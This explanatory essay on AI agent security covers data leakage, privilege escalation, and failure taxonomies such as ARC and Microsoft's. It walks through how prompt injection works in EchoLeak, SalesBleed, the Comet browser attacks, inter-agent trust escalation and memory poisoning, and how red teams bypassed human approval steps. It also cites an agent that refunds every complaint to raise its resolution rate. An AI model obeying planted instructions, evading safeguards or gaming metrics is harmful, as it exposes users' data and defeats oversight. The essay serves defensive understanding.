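# How AI agents come to leak data, exceed their permissions and act unsafely: misbehaviour, manipulation and faulty tools

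## What an AI agent is and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is any program or service that accepts requests from the model, such as an email account, a customer database, a web browser or a computer's command line. Organisations use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, write software and analyse security data.

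An agent's output, unlike a chatbot's, can take effect before anyone has read it. An operator can filter a harmful sentence, but filtering comes too late once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) put this irreversibility first among their reasons for treating agent safety separately from language model safety. They add that errors compound, because each action changes the files and databases the agent relies on for its next decision.

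Agents fail in three broad ways. The model's reasoning or aims can be faulty, an outsider can manipulate the agent, or a tool it relies on can break or be unsuited to the job. Any of these can expose private data, lead the agent to use access that nobody granted for the task, or result in a harmful act or a false statement.

### The agent loop

Every agent runs on a repeating cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this cycle using Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. An ordinary program called the harness surrounds the model. The harness starts by assembling a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the surroundings (such as the folder in which the agent is working) and the user's request. The tool list is also text. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description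 in plain English and the parameters that the tool accepts. For example, a weather tool has the description "Get weather alerts for a US state".

The harness sends this prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model extends the sequence with new tokens, and the software turns these back into text. The new text is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that prints the contents of a file. If the text requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the files that the agent has changed,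 with the closing message little more than a notice that the work is finished.

Codex's requests to the model are stateless, so each one includes the whole conversation so far, and the model has no other record of the past. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, so the harness compacts a long conversation by replacing it with a shorter version. Many agents also keep notes in files or databases and read them back in later sessions. Such memory can fail even without an attacker. Li and colleagues warn that compaction may silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then continues towards its goal without that constraint.

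Instructions, tool descriptions, user requests, old messages and tool results thus all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Codex labels the items in its initial prompt with roles, which rank from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". Bolin describes a role as an indication of how much weight the content should have. The label influences the model but does not prevent it from acting on a sentence in a web page or an invoice.

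*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A programmer can send a visitor's input to the database separately from the query, and the database engine will then never execute that input as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that a model takes as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to instruct it.

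### Whose authority a tool call uses

The model only writes requests, such as to open a file or send an email. The harness or a tool carries out each request using a credential (a password, key or token) that proves to the mail server or database that the caller is allowed to do this. Whose credential it is depends on the agent's setup. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop may run commands with the programmer's own rights. A customer-service agent may have its own account, which it uses to read every customer's records. A user can also delegate part of their access to an agent for a particular purpose.

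CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes agents that run from start to finish with no active user from agents that act for a user and carry that user's identity and intent through the work. Technical standards exist for delegating to the second kind. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, relies on an older standard, OAuth, in which a server issues a token that gives its holder certain access. But *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still lists delegation among its open questions, along with how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has pieced together from several sources.

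Restrictions on one of an agent's tools may not apply to the others. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems) covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user adds through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

A database normally cannot determine why a request with a valid credential was made. Computer security faced this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, would write debugging output to any file the user named. It also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the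 same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no right to touch those records, and the compiler had not broken any rule. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler "serves two masters" because it held authority from both the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to which file. A confused deputy is a program in this position, which has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy also asked who was to blame, and answered that the code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence.

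His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file but could not have one for the billing file, so the trick would fail. The problem is harder for an agent, because it reads its employer's wishes and a stranger's in the same stream of text, whereas the compiler received the file name and its own licence through separate mechanisms. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks designers cannot remove the confusion, so he advises them to reduce its likelihood and impact.

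The usual way to limit the impact is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege* explicitly applies the rule to processes that act on behalf of users. For conventional software, an administrator can usually work out the required access in advance. A payroll program, for example, reads the same tables every month. An agent told to settle a complaint may need the invoice, the delivery record or the refund system, and nobody knows which until it has read the complaint. Booth and colleagues list as unsolved the question of how to establish least privilege when the designer cannot fully predict what the agent will have to do. It is easier to grant the agent everything it might ever need, but that puts it in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

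One harm that follows from such access is data leakage, in which information reaches someone who should not have it, whether or not anyone intended that. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's classic tutorial on computer security, defined privacy as the ability to decide whether, when and to whom one's information is released. A leak takes that decision away from the information's owner. Li and colleagues distinguish exfiltration, in which an agent sends data to an unauthorised destination, often at an attacker's prompting, from unintended exposure, in which the agent includes sensitive data in an answer, a log or a tool request without recognising that it has done so.

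Privilege escalation is gaining or using access beyond what was granted for the task. In the narrow sense, it means only gaining such access, as when someone with permission to read finds a way to become an administrator. The broader sense matters more for agents, because an agent with wide permissions can do a great deal of damage without gaining new ones.

### Failure modes and hazards

A failure mode is the way in which a system fails, and a hazard is the harm that results. When an agent leaks a file, the leak is the hazard and the error that led to it is the failure mode. Discussions of agent safety often confuse the two. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) distinguishes them in its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design.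 The framework names three failure modes.

ARC's "agent failure" corresponds to agent misbehaviour, in which the agent does not operate as intended because of poor performance, misalignment or unreliability. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems*, a web page that accompanies the framework, gives the example of a customer-service agent that refunds every complaint without checking any, because refunds raise its "resolution rate". In another example, a code-review agent recommends a security function that does not exist. ARC classes both as agent failure, although the refunding agent pursues the wrong aim and the code reviewer makes a mistake.

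In external manipulation, a malicious actor causes the agent to depart from its intended behaviour. GovTech describes an email agent that obeys a hidden line in an incoming message and forwards a month of correspondence to the sender. The attack can also happen during training. Someone may add doctored examples to the code used to train a programming assistant, so that certain phrases later cause it to suggest vulnerable code.

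Tool or resource malfunction covers tools that fail, that an attacker has compromised, or that are inadequate. In GovTech's simplest example, a customer database begins to stall for 30 seconds at a time, and the software connecting it to the agent handles the delays badly, so a batch of 100 requests ends in failed transactions and inconsistent data. In another example, an attacker breaks into a sign-in service, which then accepts forged credentials, and a payment agent approves fraudulent transactions as a result. ARC classes this as a tool malfunction because the attacker compromised the sign-in service and never interacted with the agent. Incident counts that put every case involving an attacker under external manipulation will therefore differ from counts that follow ARC.

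The framework sorts hazards into nine classes, four of security and five of safety.

| Type | Hazard class | What it covers | GovTech's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Data | Theft, exposure, corruption or ransom of files and databases | An agent exports customers' credit card details to an outside server |
| Security | Application | System failures, backdoors, misuse of software | A code-writing agent inserts a backdoor into an internal application |
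| Security | Infrastructure and network | Overload, eavesdropping, intrusion into connected systems | An agent starts heavy tasks without limit until a cloud service fails |
| Security | Identity and access management | Impersonation, unauthorised control, privilege escalation | An agent moves from read-only to administrator rights and creates new accounts |
| Safety | Illegal and CBRNE activities | Crime, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | An agent gives instructions for making controlled substances |
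| Safety | Discriminatory or hateful content | Hate speech and biased decisions | A hiring agent ranks candidates with ethnic minority names lower |
| Safety | Inappropriate content | Vulgar, violent or sexual material, or promotion of self-harm | A customer-service chatbot produces graphic violent images |
| Safety | Compromise of user safety | Misinformation or actions that endanger users | A medical agent advises a patient to stop essential medication because of invented drug interactions |
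| Safety | Misrepresentation | False information and errors that spread uncorrected | An agent posts invented news stories about political candidates |

Unsafe behaviour here means an action or statement by the agent that harms people, property or systems. It can occur in any of these classes and includes both the false medical advice and the overloaded cloud service.

ARC links the lists by requiring each risk that an organisation records to originate in an element of the system, correspond to a failure mode and result in at least one hazard. The elements are the agent's components (the model, its tools, instructions and memory), the design of the wider system, and the agent's capabilities, such as executing code or searching the internet. For example, Khoo and colleagues include the risk of badly built tools that do not verify a user's identity or permissions before a privileged action.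 The element is the tools component, the failure mode is tool malfunction, and the hazard falls under identity and access management. Some combinations make no sense (instructions, for example, cannot have a tool malfunction), and the framework advises organisations to keep only risks supported by research or real cases. GovTech's own register lists 46 risks, each with recommended controls.

Khoo and colleagues call the division of hazards into security and safety a heuristic for finding risks and warn against treating it as a rigid taxonomy. That is sensible, because a single incident can easily fall into several classes. For example, if an attacker takes over a company's social media agent and has it publish false news, the incident involves both unauthorised control and misrepresentation.

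*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, objects to a different confusion, which is treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternative categories when the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. The paper instead classifies each incident by source, behaviour and harm. Its terms can confuse readers familiar with ARC, because it uses "failure mode" for the agent's behaviour, such as acting without confirmation, while ARC's failure modes are closer to its sources. It also includes a source that has no obvious place in ARC, namely outdated or misleading information that the agent reads in its surroundings, with no attacker involved and every tool working.

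### One leak, three causes

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent to answer queries about invoices. The agent reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies. Its account can open every customer's file and send email to any address, but its instructions allow it to send account documents only to the email address on the customer's record. One customer is a bakery, Hale & Sons, whose file contains its bank details and two years of invoices. In each of the following versions, Peter Hahn, who has no connection to the bakery, ends up with its file.

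In the version where the agent misjudges, Hahn has received one of the bakery's invoices in the post by mistake and writes to point this out, quoting the customer number. The lookup tool returns the correct record. The model drafts a reply and attaches the bakery's whole file for reference, although Hahn did not ask for it and the prompt contained both the rule and the bakery's registered address. This undramatic error is probably typical. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the most common failure during execution is a wrong argument in a tool call, such as the wrong recipient for an email.

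Suppose Hahn wants the complete file of Hale & Sons. He sends a harmless question about delivery times with a PDF attached. The PDF contains a notice, in white letters on a white page, saying that company policy has changed and that replies must include that file. The harness extracts the text and adds it to the prompt, where the model treats it as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, called "indirect" because the planted text is in content that the agent reads in the course of its work. Hahn needs no password because he uses the access that the agent's account already has, much as the user at Tymshare used the compiler's.

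In the version with a faulty tool, Hahn is a customer of the wholesaler and uses his registered address to ask for his own file. The agent requests the right record, but the wholesaler has recently moved its database, and the lookup tool now joins Hahn's name and address to the documents of Hale & Sons. The agent sends those documents to the address on the record, as its instructions require.

The bakery suffers the same hazard, a data leak, in all three versions, and someone who saw only the outgoing email could not tell which version had occurred. An investigator would need the prompt, the tool calls and the tool results to find the cause. The obvious repairs also differ. The misjudgement calls for a more reliable model, the attack for some defence against planted text, and the faulty lookup for a corrected database.

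The causes overlap more than the example suggests. Every invoice that the broken tool returned carried the bakery's name, which a careful agent would have noticed, and *AgentDoG* counts excessive trust in a tool's output as improper tool use by the agent. A model that could tell a policy from a line in a PDF would have ignored Hahn's notice, so the injection can also be described as a failure of the model as well as an attack by Hahn. If the agent's account had been able to open only the files of customers who had proved their identity, Hahn could not have obtained the bakery's file in the first two versions, whatever the model decided.

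These overlaps allow three views of the main danger. The first is that attackers matter most, because they search for the input that does the most damage and keep trying, while accidents are not directed at causing harm. The second is that the agent's own conduct matters most, because a model can misread its task or pursue the wrong goal without an adversary, and may do so wherever it runs. The third is that faulty tools and loose permissions matter most, because even a mistaken or manipulated model cannot leak a file it has no means to open.

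The views differ partly on a question of fact, which is which failure mode has done the most harm so far. Safety tests are a poor guide to that, as Li and colleagues found that the field disproportionately tests risks imposed from outside and neglects those internal to the agent. The views also differ on whether training can teach a model to ignore planted instructions, which David C doubts it can ever do completely. Another disagreement is over how to divide the blame when an agent under test enters a real organisation's systems and the model, the test's designers and the surrounding software have all contributed. The practical question is whether narrow permissions and human approval would contain all three failures. The faulty lookup is the hard case because Hahn was a genuine customer, the agent asked for the correct record, and a person asked to approve the reply would have seen the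 right name and address.

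## The view that attackers are the main danger

People who regard attackers as the main danger point out that an agent's model reads a single stream of text. Anyone who can get words into that stream has some chance of steering the agent, which then acts with its owner's authority. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and that this also leaves them open to instructions from strangers.

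The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first among threats to language model applications in 2025, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, called indirect prompt injection "potentially the most significant failure mode" for agents in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). The team argued that every system taking in outside data has this weakness and that one successful injection can set off other failures.

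The main argument for ranking attackers above accidents is that attackers persist. An accident occurs when an ordinary request happens to hit a weak spot in the model, whereas an attacker searches for the weak spot and can use it again. Willison therefore distrusts the filters that vendors sell as "guardrails". Vendors often claim that these filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter does catch 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at 14 attempts and reaches 92% at 50. Fifty emails cost almost nothing to send. The assumption of independence is crude because a filter may block the same wording every time, but an attacker can change the wording after each failure.

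### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the agent's input box. For example, someone might open a shop's customer-service chat and persuade the agent to look up another customer's order. Reddy and Gujral cite a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro that distinguished two aims of such attacks. In goal hijacking, the model carries out the attacker's task instead of its own, and in prompt leaking, it reveals its hidden instructions.

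In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read later, as Peter Hahn did with his PDF. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a web page whose hidden text caused a chatbot to override its rules. Microsoft calls this technique cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. The attacker can put the text in an email, a calendar invitation, a support ticket or a picture. Some agents work by looking at a screen and moving the mouse, and an attacker can give these agents instructions in text too small for a person to notice.

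Security researchers worry more about the indirect form because the attacker needs no account and no contact with the agent. The victim is usually the person using the agent at the time, who may have done nothing unusual.

Writers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral include a well-known role-play trick with which users got ChatGPT to break its content rules. Willison calls that jailbreaking and treats it as a separate issue, because the user is attacking the model's restrictions and no third party's text is involved. He thinks developers who believe prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give a napalm recipe will see it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, and will not check whether a stranger's email can be used to reach their own customer database.

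### The three conditions for a leak

Willison names three conditions that must hold together for planted text to cause a leak, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". The agent must have access to private data, take in untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and be able to send information out. The agent reads the attacker's instruction in the untrusted content, fetches the private data with its own credentials, and sends it to the attacker.

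The wholesaler's agent in the bakery example meets all three conditions. It can open every customer's file, it reads email from strangers, and it can write to any address. If the wholesaler removes its access to the files, the model may still obey Hahn's notice, but the reply will contain nothing worth stealing. If the agent keeps its access but reads only messages from the wholesaler's own staff, Hahn cannot get his notice into the prompt. If the mail software instead refuses every address except the one on the customer's record, the agent may try to send Hahn the bakery's file, but the software will block the email.

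These changes appeal to Willison because none of them relies on making the model better at recognising a trick. He thinks nobody yet knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability.

The changes can make an agent less useful, since it cannot answer customers' emails without reading them and can tell customers little without opening their files. Vendors therefore tend to restrict how the agent can send data out. Willison lists 14 products or features in which researchers had found such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave.

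It is hard to close every such route because there are so many. Any tool that requests a web page or loads an image can send data out in the address it requests, and so can a link if the user clicks it. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a case from Google's programming environment Antigravity. The security firm PromptArmor planted instructions in a web guide in letters one pixel high. Antigravity's agent collected credentials and code from the programmer's files, then had a second agent with a web browser deliver them by visiting a malicious site.

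Users can also assemble the three conditions without noticing. Someone who connects an agent to several tools through MCP may give it private data through one, untrusted content through another and a way to send data out through a third, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had an MCP tool that could read public comments from anyone, read private projects and publish proposed changes to code. An attacker could write a comment that caused the agent to copy private material into a public proposal.

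The three conditions apply to theft by planted instruction, and other harms need fewer of them. An agent with no outward channel could still delete files on a stranger's orders. In the bakery example, two of the three leaks came from the agent's misjudgement and the faulty lookup. Neither involved planted text, so keeping untrusted content away from the agent would not have addressed either cause.

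### EchoLeak

The most thoroughly documented leak of this kind concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open and adding what it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let one email from outside an organisation make Copilot send internal data to the email's author. The attack is "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the underlying technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation leads the model to use data from inside it.

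Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack step by step. The attacker first emails an employee a request to gather confidential material, worded as if it were meant for the employee. The email has no attachment and no obvious sign of malice. This wording got past Microsoft's classifier, a program that examines incoming text for injection attempts. The attacker also asks in the email that no reply mention it, so that the employee will not see where the answer came from.

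The attack takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and its search retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. Both go into the prompt. The model follows the instruction planted in the email and writes a web address containing the confidential data into its answer.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack relied on the way programs display images. When an answer includes an image, the program showing the answer automatically requests the image from its address. The server at that address records the request, including any data in the address, even if no image exists there. Aim Labs had to get past two more safeguards. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter recognised only the usual link notation and missed a variant that puts the address at the end of the text. The program also loaded images only from approved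 sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web page previews and would fetch any address it received. The program requested the image from Teams, which passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The Teams service was a second confused deputy. Copilot used the employee's access to files on the attacker's behalf, and Teams did the same with its place on the approved list. Each safeguard checked for something narrower than the danger it was meant to prevent. The classifier checked for suspicious wording, the filter for one way of writing a link, and the approved list for a familiar name.

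According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* Q&A, an attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any documents it had retrieved. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published its findings. The repairs were on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw outside the research, and told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. Organisations can also set Copilot to ignore emails from outside, which removes the untrusted content but also loses some useful answers.

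Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical and EchoLeak as the first to achieve actual data theft from a working product. That overstates the contrast, because EchoLeak was itself a demonstration by researchers. In his post about Ravia's article, Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Using images to carry data out was also familiar. Zenity, another company that sells security for agents, traces the technique to a demonstration against Microsoft's Bing by the researcher Johann Rehberger in June 2023. Aim Labs makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or could extract only very limited data, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

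### SalesBleed

Fifteen months after the EchoLeak disclosure, researchers at Zenity reported a similar leak in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents that work on customer records. Zenity named the attack SalesBleed (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

The planted text enters through a Web-to-Lead form, a standard Salesforce feature that companies use to collect enquiries on their public websites. Each submission becomes a record in the company's customer database. The attacker submits an enquiry containing hidden instructions and needs no account, password or further contact with the company. When an agent later processes the record during routine work, the model follows the hidden instructions. In Zenity's test, the agent then looked up company names and deal sizes, but the researchers point out that they could have asked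 for anything the agent's lookup tool could reach.

Salesforce had a safeguard called Trusted URLs, which removed links to unapproved sites from an agent's output. Zenity bypassed it using the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find the machine behind a web address. Before a computer can load anything from a site, it must look up the site's name, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. If an agent writes stolen data into the name, the lookup delivers the data even if no page loads.

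Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. Poireault mentions no theft by anyone other than the researchers. The fix closed the gap in Trusted URLs, so it again dealt with how data leaves the system. Agents that read public enquiries still have a stranger's words and private records in the same prompt. Zenity warns that any agent with this combination that can also display links or images is open to the same kind of attack.

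Agentforce's recent history supports this. A year before SalesBleed, Salesforce repaired a flaw in the same product named ForcedLeak, which Ravia described to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak. In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, disclosed that attackers could use public forms to extract data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches. The OECD's incident monitor records the case in *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026). The entry, whose summary is machine-written, describes the flaws as "exploited in practice", but it is weak evidence of a real theft because the only people it names as having found or used them are Capsule's researchers.

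These cases support Willison's view that closing one route by which data can leave does not fix the underlying weakness, but they do not show that criminals are stealing data this way. The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few traces. EchoLeak, for example, was designed to hide its source from the user.

### How an attacker gains the agent's access

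In March 2026, Zenity disclosed two attacks on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026). In one, the attacker sends a calendar invitation containing planted text, and the user asks the agent to accept the invitation. The agent accepts it, but also reads files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker's server. The user sees only the expected result. Bryan and colleagues call this effect "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original purpose and the attacker adds another.

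The other attack targets the user's password manager, a program that stores passwords and fills them in. The user had already signed in and allowed the agent to work with it. Zenity found that planted text could make the agent extract individual passwords or hand over the user's whole account. The attackers did not need a flaw in the password manager, because it was responding to requests from a session the user had authorised.

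The two attacks differ in how long the attacker's access lasts. In the first, the attacker can reach the files only while controlling the agent. In the second, the attacker obtains passwords, which they can use later without the agent. The second attack is privilege escalation in both the narrow and broad senses, because the attacker began with the ability to send an invitation and ended with the user's own credentials.

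Perplexity fixed the browser flaw before Zenity published. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, still calls the vulnerability "inherent" in agentic systems, because an attacker who controls the agent gets whatever access the user has given it. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the mechanism follows from how delegated access works, and users can check it by listing what their own agents can open.

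### False authority between agents

In some systems, a simple agent reads incoming requests and passes difficult ones to agents with more access, often through an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks. An attacker may then need to manipulate only the simple agent to reach data that this agent has no permission to open.

destinationCRM's *AI in CRM*, an article in a trade publication about customer-management software, describes research by the security company AppOmni into a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent look for a more capable one when it lacks the tools for a job. An attacker submits a support ticket with instructions hidden in the description. A basic agent reads the ticket in order to summarise it, follows the instructions and asks a more powerful agent for help. The powerful agent treats the request as legitimate because it came from a colleague inside the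 system. It retrieves a customer's financial history and gives it to the basic agent, which is under the attacker's influence.

The stranger's request entered the ticket as text from an unknown member of the public, but the second agent received it as a request from a trusted part of the company's own system. Microsoft added this failure to its taxonomy in 2026 as "inter-agent trust escalation". *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* defines it as a compromised agent claiming a false identity, or more permissions than it has, to an orchestrator that does not check. It compares the pattern to the confused deputy, except that the attacker causes the confusion in ordinary language.

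Microsoft's remedy is to give each agent a credential that others can verify cryptographically, and to refuse extra permissions to an agent that only claims to have a role. This would stop impostors and help with another weakness that AppOmni found, in which a system recognised supervisors by their email address and a shared key that never changed. An outsider with both could pose as a supervisor without a password and order the agent to create accounts or export customer files.

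Verifying identity would help less in the support ticket example, because the basic agent really is the company's agent and its credential would pass every check. The request would need to identify the person it was made for, and the powerful agent would need to limit its answer to what that person may see. Hardy's capabilities would have placed a similar limit on the compiler.

### Memory poisoning

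An agent without memory loses a planted instruction when the conversation ends, but if an agent keeps notes between sessions, a single planted sentence can affect conversations weeks later. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The agent reads text containing an instruction to remember something and saves it with its memory tool. In a later session, the harness retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt, where the model treats it as the user's preference. The email or web page it came from may no longer be in the prompt, so there may be nothing to show that someone else wrote it.

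Bryan and colleagues studied a memory poisoning attack on an email assistant that could read and write its own memory of procedures, past events and general facts. The attacker embedded commands in an otherwise harmless email, aiming to corrupt the memory and use it to extract data. Microsoft (2025), announcing the taxonomy, described memory poisoning as "particularly insidious" in agents that store text without checking its meaning or context. It recommended requiring approval from outside the agent for each change to memory and allowing fewer parts of the system to write to it.

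The clearest evidence of outsiders attempting this comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing it through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests the summary the visitor expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future answers. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained complete marketing copy. Website owners could add such buttons with freely available software, which was marketed as a way to improve their standing in AI answers.

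This technique falls between direct and indirect injection. The company wrote the prompt, but it reaches the assistant through the user's input box, as if the user had typed it. A defence that treats web pages and emails as untrusted might not apply to it.

The likely harm is misinformation. Microsoft imagines a finance director who clicks on such a button and some weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant recommends the company named in its notes, and the director signs a contract worth millions, believing the comparison was impartial. In another scenario, a parent asks whether an online game is suitable for an eight-year-old, and the assistant, which has a note to treat the game's publisher as an authority, doesn't mention the game's unmoderated chat. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may extend that trust to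 comments strangers have posted there.

All of these scenarios are hypothetical. Microsoft counted attempts, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and changed as vendors improved their protections. It does not identify a user who received biased advice because of them. The finding still matters for the view that attackers are the main danger, because real companies made these attempts for profit, while researchers staged the leaks from Copilot and Agentforce. It also suggests that people who manipulate agents need not be criminals in the ordinary sense.

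Breaking up Willison's three conditions would not prevent this harm, because the company in Microsoft's example needs only an assistant that reads its text and remembers it. The company steals no private data and doesn't need a way to send data out. Many assistants let users inspect and delete saved notes, but users first have to suspect that something is there.

### A year of attacks by Microsoft's red team

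The 2025 taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues lists 27 failure modes. It divides them into security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems, and puts indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning in the second group. It uses the term "failure mode" more loosely than the ARC framework does, listing an attack (indirect injection) alongside a faulty set-up (incorrect permissions) and a model error (hallucination).

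The first version relied heavily on interviews and on forecasts of how agents might fail. For the June 2026 revision, the red team could draw on twelve months of attacks against deployed agents, and it added seven failure modes.

| New failure mode | How it works |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from a third party brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
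| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it does not have, and another agent believes it |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Text or images on a screen look harmless to people but contain instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | An attacker introduces material early in a session that biases later steps |
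| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that agents place in tools and their descriptions |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

The red team reported that instructions planted in outside content "remained the most reliable initial access vector", meaning the way an attacker first gets into a system. The team often combined them with memory poisoning, because one successful injection could write a note that the agent then carried into later sessions by itself. In some attacks, an outside message led to stolen data with no human involvement after the user had started the agent. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, which the attackers could often do just by asking the agent.

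However, the failure that the red team exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, not planted instructions. Sometimes the attackers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, and sometimes they split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Planted text lets an attacker influence the agent, and a weak approval step then lets the resulting action go ahead.

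This is stronger evidence than any single demonstration because it comes from repeated tests of working products. But Microsoft describes the frequencies as "high" and "very high" without giving numbers, and a red team chooses its targets and methods. Most importantly, all seven additions to the taxonomy describe something that an attacker does or can exploit. One would expect this from a team whose job is to attack, however many mistakes the agents made on their own. The red team can therefore report which kind of attack works best, but not whether attacks do more harm than an agent's own mistakes.

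## The view that the agent's own conduct is the main danger

People who consider the agent's own conduct the main danger point first to how much agents are used for ordinary work. An attacker has to pick a target and find a way in, whereas an agent that tends to misjudge who may see a document will make that mistake in every office that installs it. Filters for planted text don't help, because the agent is handling a genuine request from someone entitled to make it. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, therefore call leakage during routine work a "first-order" safety concern, distinct from theft by an attacker.

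### Errors and misaligned aims

An agent that misbehaves without an attacker may have made an error or may be working towards a result its owner does not want. One way to tell is to ask whether its action would have been acceptable if everything the action relied on had been true. If so, the agent made an error, and if not, its aim was at fault. "Aim" here means only the result towards which an agent's actions tend, and implies nothing about what a model experiences.

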